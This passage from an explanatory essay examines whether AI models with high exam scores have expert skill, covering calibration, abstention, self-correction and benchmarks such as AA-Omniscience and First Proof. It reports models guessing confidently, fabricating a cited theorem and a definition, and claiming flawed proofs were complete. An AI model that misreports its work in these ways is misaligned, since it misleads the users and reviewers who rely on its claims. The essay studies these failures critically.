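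A third group that could exchange text messages with an experienced biologist would have helped to separate these explanations. If that group had done just as badly, the problem would lie in teaching manual work through text, which human experts would struggle with too. If it had done much better, the models would probably be missing something the biologist knows.

The results also come from mid-2025 models, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the study. Newer models may give fewer wrong answers, and people may have become better at using them.

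### Traces of skill

People leave evidence of their skills even when they can't describe them. A chess master can't list all the patterns he recognises, but a record of his games contains the moves those patterns led him to choose. A program that learns to predict those moves picks up some of his skill without any description of it. Similarly, the history of a software project shows code before and after a programmer fixed it, troubleshooting records show what people tried when an experiment went wrong, and videos show how a technician moves her hands.

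A recording can preserve details its maker did not know were important. A photograph of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor hanging just above the electrode, a detail nobody had thought to write down. Collins noted that visitors to a laboratory could apparently rely on memory but were not supposed to take photographs.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives this argument some support, at least for people. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because students traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without one. But these participants could also practise and see the results, and they may have learned much of the skill that way. A model that only watched the videos could not learn from its own attempts.

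Recordings also leave things out. Scientists publish few of their failures, and much of what they say to each other goes unrecorded. Collins and Thorne think the unrecorded talk is the serious gap. They describe how Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of detectors. The paper looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small groups of experts, and that models have no access to these groups.

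However, some of the physicists' reasons were available in writing. The physicists had not heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little in science, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might find similar warning signs in the literature. They object that a statistical filter would rule out radical new ideas, but the physicists ran a similar risk, and one mentioned the chance of "missing an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne do not report giving such papers to models, so their argument does not show how well models would sort them.

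Collins and Thorne tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one of which contains a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the probability of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch. Every model's answer was yes. Collins and Thorne also asked people, and all ten whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case it is better not to switch. They excluded four other people's answers, two of them for giving no explanation, so the human result may look a little better than it was.

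Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail on new problems until people have written about them. But people had already written about the usefulness of goats and the shortage of petrol after an apocalypse. The models were probably trained on text about both and did not apply it. Collins and Thorne also mention a variant in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they say they don't know how.

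They expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have discussed it online. If that happens, it won't show whether the models reason better or have just read the answer. To find out, researchers would need to write many similar puzzles, keep them unpublished, and see whether later models do better on them.

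## Do models that answer well know when they are likely to be wrong?

An expert who lacks some know-how can admit it and send the question to a colleague. A model with the same gap would do less harm if it could identify when its answer was probably wrong. Most exams provide no evidence of this ability, because candidates don't state their confidence and lose nothing by guessing.

### Calibration and discrimination

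Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and states a confidence of 70% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers it gave 70% confidence are right. But its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

A second model also gets 70 of 100 questions right. Its stated confidence is 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user who checks only the 40 answers with lower confidence will find 24 of the 30 errors.

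Researchers use three measures to describe such differences:

- **Expected calibration error** compares stated confidence with accuracy. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
- **The Brier score** is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
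- **AUROC**, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) warns that a better Brier score does not by itself demonstrate better calibration, because the score also reflects discrimination.

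Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If the second model had stated 99% and 80% instead of 90% and 40%, it would have been badly overconfident, like the doctors who overestimated the chance of pneumonia. But its AUROC would still be 0.79. Anyone with a sample of marked answers could correct its stated confidence, for example by reading 80% as 40%, but this kind of correction would not help with the first model.

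Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is different from how many it gets right. A model could answer only a tenth of an exam's questions correctly and still identify exactly which ones. High accuracy with poor discrimination is harder to detect, because a model that makes few mistakes can look well calibrated just by always being confident. A model that scores 96.4% on GPQA Diamond and gives 100% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of only 3.6 percentage points. It also makes only about seven errors, too few to measure discrimination well.

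### Why models guess

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also showed models a proposed answer and measured the probability the models assigned to it being true, a method known as P(True). Separately, they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use P(True).

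Later stages of training can make calibration worse. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared these stages in four families of small open models. Preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Moon then rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, called a temperature, that makes them all more or less extreme. After this correction, calibration was about as good as before preference training, and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, had hardly changed. So preference training had mostly made the models' probabilities too extreme.

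Scoring can lead a model to answer even when its confidence is low, which overconfidence does not explain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing. A right answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so it should always answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used four-option test, where a random guess earns 0.25 points on average.

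Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right, and scores about 70. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that guesses. If each wrong answer lost a point, the model that guesses would score about 70 − 30 = 40, and the other would still score 60.

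Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, while one that is 90% sure would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

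The argument applies to people too, since a sensible candidate will guess rather than skip a question on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. But a doctor who guesses at work may harm a patient, while a model that developers train and select only by its scores on such exams never faces a comparable consequence.

An early experiment by Terven and colleagues supports the claim that rewards shape guessing. They trained models of two sizes, either with 1 point for right answers and 0 for everything else, or with a penalty for errors. They then scored the models on new questions, again penalising errors. The models trained with the penalty did better in all six combinations of model and question set, partly as expected, since they were trained on the rule used to judge them. In five of the six, however, even these models scored lower than they would have by never answering. A penalty can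 stop a model from guessing, but the model still has to recognise which of its answers are guesses.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models could not search the web, and the instructions told them that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The main measure is the Omniscience Index:

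100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers add nothing to the numerator. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores 0. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

In November 2025, GPT-5 in its high-effort setting shared the highest accuracy, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions, for an index of about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but a hallucination rate of only 48% according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that announced the benchmark. It had the best index of all:

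| Model | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | Just above 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | About −10 |

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a model that never answered, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 gave about as many correct answers as each other, but GPT-5 gave far more wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on the index than GPT-5 with less than half the accuracy.

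The index deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. But the instructions don't state the size of the penalty, so a model that answered when it was 40% sure would lose points on average under a rule it wasn't given. The hallucination rate also doesn't distinguish good judgment from general caution, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

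Scores have since risen a great deal. A revised version, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Leading models are no longer more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on such questions.

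But the best models still rank differently on accuracy than on abstention. Versions of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the three highest accuracies, between 66% and 68%. Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) have the lowest hallucination rates. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. A user who chose Claude Fable 5.1 for its accuracy would get over four times as many wrong answers as with Gemini 4 Carbon.

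These comparisons cover only a few leading models, and the two measures could still be related across all 86. The net score rewards accuracy, which is why two of the most accurate models also rank second and third on it.

Models that decline to answer more often may not be better calibrated either. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that models would mostly be unable to answer, for example because the events happened after their training. They measured how often each model declined or hedged, and how well calibrated it was when it did answer. The correlation between the two was 0.33, but with so few models the 95% interval was wide, from −0.20 to 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged most often, on 86% of the questions, but was only moderately calibrated on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini did so on just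 28% and had the second-best calibration. The program that labelled the responses agreed only moderately with human coders.

### Difficult exams and uncertain diagnoses

When Phan and colleagues first ran Humanity's Last Exam, they asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer. GPT-4o and o1 got fewer than one question in ten right but were usually confident in their answers, so both had calibration errors above 80%.

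The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates this result. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence will get about 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the questions it got wrong, its confidence on them will be 80% and its accuracy zero. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed, so models of that generation were bound to look more overconfident on it than on an ordinary exam. Even so, a model with good discrimination should have been less confident on questions this obscure.

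Script concordance tests measure how doctors respond to a different kind of uncertainty, the kind they face when they get new information about a patient. A typical item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a finding, such as a normal scan. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Candidates earn credit for agreeing with a panel of experienced doctors, not for choosing a single right answer. If six panel members choose +1 and three choose +2, an answer of +1 earns full credit and +2 earns half.

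*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 750 such questions and compared them with medical students, residents and senior doctors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 68%, well below what such models score on multiple-choice medical exams. The models matched students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. The models also chose the extreme ratings too often, treating findings as more decisive than the panels did.

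This is some of the most direct evidence that models with high exam scores can handle uncertainty less well than experts, but it has limits. The panel can be wrong, so a model that disagreed with it could occasionally be right. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Finally, the comparison is with doctors' judgments about evidence, which could be good even if the probabilities doctors state are poor, as they were in the pneumonia study.

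### Do models act on their confidence?

A model might have useful information about its own errors but not use it when deciding whether to answer. To test this, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained much more often on questions where its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did, and three other models behaved similarly.

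But abstaining did little to improve GPT-4o's accuracy. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only about five points higher. If its other answers stayed the same, abstaining removed roughly 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. The prompt encouraged it to abstain by stating that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one.

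Kumaran and colleagues also found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that differed between confident and unconfident answers. They then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the least confident setting and 7.0% at the most confident. This is good evidence that something related to confidence controls abstention. However, they had defined confident cases partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so the intervention may also have acted directly on the tendency to abstain.

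Models follow explicit instructions about confidence only loosely. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, it abstained more as they raised the threshold. But when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction called for it to answer every time.

The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the confidence threshold does. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that instructed them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%, because the line named abstention as a reply. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which increases the penalty for an error, changed the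 abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

Larger models abstain more as the confidence threshold rises. Moon reports that four leading models did so in Kalai and colleagues' own tests. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many correct answers are lost when models decline to answer, by asking them for a best guess on every question they had declined. GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of a set of questions about obscure facts, and 53% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also more than half of those it would have got right. The same kind of instruction made Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, decline almost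 every question.

Zong and colleagues did better by asking the model to state its confidence, telling it how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would be scored, and giving it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. If they had instead kept the same number of answers by choosing those with the highest stated confidence, 32% would have been wrong. This model, at least, did not fully use the information in its stated confidence when it decided whether to answer.

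### Training models to abstain

Moon tried to close this gap by training a small open model to answer only when its confidence was above a stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model did not learn the general rule. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in its training, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% versus 31%). Its caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, it answered about 1% of questions, but over 90% when the prompt also asked it to keep replies to a few words. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly fixed the first problem but not the second.

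The low hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon suggest that developers of large models can do much better than this. But Argon also gave fewer correct answers. Its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It could be good at recognising when it would be wrong, or it could be declining many questions it would have got right. Asking it for a best guess on each question it declined, as Zong and colleagues did, would show which.

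Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B, an open model. Their baseline showed an answer only if the model's own P(True), calibrated on a separate set of trivia questions, was above a threshold of 65% or 85%. They trained the separate component, which they call a selector, on 8,000 answers they had marked as right or wrong. On new trivia questions, averaged over both thresholds, the baseline showed 20% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong. The selector showed 31%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the baseline. Training the model itself by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers and penalties for errors, gave inconsistent results across three runs.

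The selector worked less well on a different set of questions, taken from people's web searches. It still ranked answers better than the baseline did, but its average score was slightly below zero, the score for showing no answers. Some of the apparent errors were valid answers that the automatic marking had rejected, but correcting a sample of them did not lift the score above zero. At the 85% threshold, the selector showed only 4.3% of the answers to these questions, and about a third of those were marked wrong.

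## Can models find mistakes, including their own?

Users can use low confidence scores to decide which answers to check, but not to find out what is wrong with them. An expert can often find the faulty step and fix it. That takes three abilities: finding errors in other people's work, finding errors in one's own, and repairing them. Someone can have one without the others. For example, an editor may notice a plot hole without knowing how to fix it, even though the novelist who missed it could fix it easily.

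### Solving and checking

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but one multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work.

Checking a long argument can be harder than producing one. Someone solving a problem needs only one route to the answer and can choose methods she knows well, while a checker has to follow whatever route someone else took. Knowing the right answer doesn't help the checker much, because an argument with a mistake in the middle can still reach a true conclusion. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, cite the example of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, but was only 50% accurate when grading IMO proofs.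 Graders can award up to seven points for a proof, so 50% may be better than chance, but it is still poor for a system that can solve most of the problems.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues compared how well models and people produce text and images with how well they judge them. To test judgment, they asked models to choose the right output from several candidates or to answer questions about what the models had just produced. The models often matched people at producing text and images but did worse than people at judging them. West and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to produce expert-like output directly, while a person usually has to understand a subject first.

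*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines "keystone" questions, which a person can normally answer only if she understands a concept. A model could answer such a question, for example by defining the concept correctly, and then fail to apply the concept. The paper concludes that such failures are pervasive and that researchers should re-examine whether benchmarks are valid.

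In both methods, a model can fail the second task for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Choosing among similar candidates may be harder than writing one acceptable answer. A model that defines a haiku correctly and then writes one with too many syllables may be bad at counting syllables. People can also know a definition and misapply it, like the undergraduates with an A in mechanics who couldn't name the basic approach to a problem. The studies are better evidence for the claim that one ability doesn't guarantee the other than for the claim that models understand nothing.

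### Recall and precision

Researchers describe a checker's performance by its recall, the share of real errors it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors. A checker that flags every sentence has perfect recall but is useless, because it doesn't distinguish sentences with errors from correct ones.

Suppose one of the 200 claims in a paper is false, and a checker catches 80% of errors but also wrongly flags 5% of sound claims. On average, it will raise 0.8 correct flags and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 false ones. Its precision is

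0.8 / (0.8 + 9.95) ≈ 7%

so a reader would have to look into about 13 flags for each real error. If 100 of the 200 claims were false, the same checker would raise 80 correct flags and only five false ones, for a precision of 94%. A checker that works well on students' homework could therefore waste a lot of time on carefully written papers.

Running a checker several times and counting every flag raises recall but usually lowers precision. In the first example, a second independent run would raise recall to 96% but nearly double the false flags, and precision would fall below 5%.

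### A model's own errors

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback (information the model didn't produce, such as an error message from a program), and that trying to do so could make their answers worse. A later review by Kamoi and colleagues, also summarised in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found no convincing case of models correcting themselves using only their own comments, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it.

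But the models did not always lack the necessary knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else, and they often corrected an error only when it was in someone else's text. The benchmark measures this difference as a "blind spot rate", which averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was similar across model sizes and families.

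Models also used more words that signal a correction after errors from outside than after their own errors, 179.5% more on one set of mathematics problems and 73.6% more on another. Making a model continue its answer with "But" or "However" was often enough to make it correct itself. *Self-Correction Bench* therefore describes the ability as latent and attributes models' failure to use it to training data with few examples of people correcting themselves.

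Another test used mistakes that the models had made themselves and not corrected. The models had the knowledge to catch these mistakes too. But this test exaggerates the blind spot because it leaves out every mistake that a model corrected the first time. Even a model that caught half of all errors, regardless of who made them, would seem to have a blind spot on this test. The comparison with planted errors doesn't have this problem.

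If the trouble is that a model treats its own text differently, showing it that text in a new conversation might help, as *Cross-Context Review* proposes. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of groups of models that search for proofs, includes an example of such a check working. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed to have solved a problem and to have shown that a known bound could be improved. A separate Gemini checker found fatal flaws in the argument, and a GPT checker also rejected the proof on its merits. The records show a third rejection, from Claude, but this was a connection error that the software had stored as a "no", so only two of the three recorded rejections were independent judgments.

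The 14 models in the blind spot study did not include reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models now often run inside systems that make many attempts and check each one. In 2026, a system of this kind built on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially entered the IMO. It scored 30 out of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). Official graders gave full marks to its proofs for four of the six problems and one point each to the other two. Both the system's own checker and a separate jury of models had credited those two failed proofs.

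The checker may still catch errors, but the graders wouldn't see them, because the system submits only proofs that pass its checks. Any wrong proof that a user sees is therefore one that the checker accepted.

### Errors in other people's work

Models have become much better at finding errors in short proofs. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, on 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems. Earlier researchers had marked every step in these proofs as right or wrong. Over eight runs, the model found about 90% of the wrong steps, although combining runs this way tends to catch more errors at the risk of more false alarms.

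Research papers are longer than competition proofs, and models tend to do worse as the text they have to consider grows. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite a proof as a series of small parts, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks one part at a time. They collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. The model found clearly more of these errors when it checked the parts than when it was given the whole text at once. On the competition proofs, the two methods found a similar share of the errors.

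SPOT, a benchmark from 2025, covers several sciences and includes mistakes such as duplicated figures. It counts only errors that a paper's authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. This makes the listed errors trustworthy, but the list is probably incomplete, so a flag scored as false may point to a real mistake that nobody has acknowledged. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which presents the benchmark, recommends that experts review what models flag.

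Google researchers later tested their Paper Assistant Tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) gives 21.1% as the best original result and reports that a single request to a current model now finds more than half of the errors. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. 21.1% doesn't correspond to a whole number of errors out of 29, so it may be an average over several runs or a result for the whole benchmark. Newer models may also have seen the retraction notices in training.

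The Google paper suggests that if arXiv, the site where many researchers post their work, had run such a check on every submission, it would have caught more than half of these errors in advance. This claim is about recall, the share of errors that the check catches. Whether researchers would put up with the checks depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. Because every paper in the test contained a known error, the test can't show how many false flags sound papers would get.

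### First Proof

The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, tests models on problems from real research whose solutions nobody has published. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first ten problems that February, explains that they cover only the last stage of research, proving an answer to a question someone has already chosen.

The organisers tried public models themselves, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and, after consulting experts, thought at least six of its proofs were likely to be correct. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the entries together solved "maybe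 eight" problems, but he says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would overstate what a published result proved, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

Nobody formally graded those proofs, so the organisers ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that call public models many times and check the results. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems.

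Who noticed that the other 22 proofs had failed? In four cases, the system clearly stated that its solution was incomplete. In two more there were partial signs, such as an opening line that called the solution partial, followed by pages written as if it were complete. For the remaining 16, the organisers credit the referees with finding the problem. Five of the 22 show the range:

| Problem and system | What was wrong | Did the system admit it? |
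|---|---|---|
| 2, Momus (Princeton) | It relied on a theorem that did not apply. | Yes, it conceded that the solution was partial. |
| 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | It "quoted" a theorem that matched what it had to prove, from a paper that contains no such theorem. | No |
| 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | It cited a result as true everywhere that is true only almost everywhere. | No, it claimed a complete proof. |
| 5, Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | It listed conditions that would be sufficient but did not show that any of them held. | Yes |
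| 10, Momus (Princeton) | It made up a definition of the central concept. | No |

The systems tended to work through routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, so someone who judged the proofs by their general care would be misled. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint ChatGPT's error on problem 5. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls grading AI-written proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Howlett (2026), *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

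The count may understate the models' ability to notice mistakes, because it leaves out errors that a system caught before submitting its proof. OpenAI's prompt also told ChatGPT to "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which does little to encourage a model to admit failure. A prompt that asked for a list of doubtful steps might have produced more admissions.

Extra checking by other models had mixed results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, mainly used the same model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but could consult others. It passed six problems, including two on which ChatGPT had relied on false citations, but it cost $3,186 compared with ChatGPT's $117. UCLA's system also ran on ChatGPT's model and cost $4,799, but it passed five problems, no more than ChatGPT alone. ProofCouncil's advantage could also come from more attempts rather than better checking.

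In the third round, in October 2026, a wrong proof could earn a negative score, while declining to answer earned zero. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using mainly GPT-6 Astra, got nine of the ten problems right, and Astra alone got seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Frontier systems thus make far fewer errors on such problems than they did in February, but Astra still submitted three proofs that the referees did not accept as correct.

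Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined to submit anything for five problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it got three of the other five right. A system that recognises a failed proof should decline to submit it, but two of the proofs Siege did submit still fell short, and we don't know whether the five it held back were wrong. MerLean, which also used Astra, got only four problems right, so building a larger system around a strong model can also make the results worse.

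### Proof checkers and tests

A mathematician can also check a proof with a program that is not a language model. In a formal language such as Lean, every symbol has one exact meaning, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if one doesn't. A model connected to Lean therefore gets the outside feedback that early attempts at self-correction lacked, and can keep revising until the proof passes.

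Models now do very well under these conditions. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified proofs, four systems had perfect scores at the end of October, and Astra had 99%. These scores don't show how much the checker contributed, since the problems differ from those in First Proof.

Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that its kernel checks a formal statement, not whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone translating a theorem about certain numbers into Lean accidentally requires them to be both less than 3 and greater than 5. No number meets that condition, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. A person still has to compare the translation with the original.

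In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts with claimed solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. Many results have no formal proof, partly because Lean's libraries don't yet cover much of modern research. Barkallah and colleagues point out that translating a single research project into Lean can take experts months or years.

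Software tests play a similar role for programmers. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It is weaker than a formal proof because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. For example, a sorting program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass a test whose input is 3, 1, 2.

With a good checker, a model that often makes mistakes can be part of a system that rarely delivers one. Human experts also rely on outside checks, including referees and colleagues. But part of the system's ability to detect errors then comes from the checker, and that part is missing in work where no such checker exists. A compiler can reject an invalid proof within seconds, but no program can do the same for a wrong diagnosis or bad legal advice.

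## Do models notice when a question is badly posed?

Experts sometimes have to tell a client that a request leaves out a crucial detail, rests on a mistake or aims at the wrong goal. Exams almost never test this skill, because examiners remove bad questions before candidates see them. A proof checker doesn't test it either, since it can show that a model's proof is invalid but not that the model has been trying to prove the wrong theorem.

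MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, takes some of its questions from recent research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a language model drafts each of these questions and checks that it is well posed and self-contained, and then a member of the team reviews it. Anyone who takes such a test can assume that each question has one answer and includes everything needed to find it, but nobody has done these checks on the questions that come up at work.

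### Problem finding in people

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems, which someone else has formulated, from discovered problems, which people must formulate themselves. In a study described in *The Creative Vision* (1976), they gave art students 27 objects and asked them to arrange some into a still life and draw it. Students who handled more of the objects and explored them more closely before drawing tended to produce work that art experts rated more original. These students also tended to be more successful as artists years later.

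In 1983, James Voss and colleagues asked undergraduates and specialists on the Soviet Union how they would raise Soviet crop production. The specialists devoted about a quarter of their answers to working out what the problem was, such as by discussing why earlier policies had failed, compared with about 1% for the undergraduates, who mostly went straight to solutions. The physics PhD students who took longer than novices to sort problems had a similar habit. But these studies don't show how often experts would notice that a problem has no solution.

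### Four kinds of bad question

| Flaw | Example | What an expert would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. | Ask for the weight. |
| False premise | A student asks for a proof that every odd number above 1 is prime. | Point out that 9 is not prime. |
| No correct option | A quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. | Reject all three. |
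| Wrong question | A man who takes painkillers every day asks which brand is best for headaches. | Explain that taking painkillers too often can cause headaches. |

Researchers can create the first three flaws by altering good questions, so they can easily produce thousands of test items. It is harder to test whether a model notices that someone is asking the wrong question, because the question has a good answer and someone has to judge whether a different question would have been more useful.

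### Missing information

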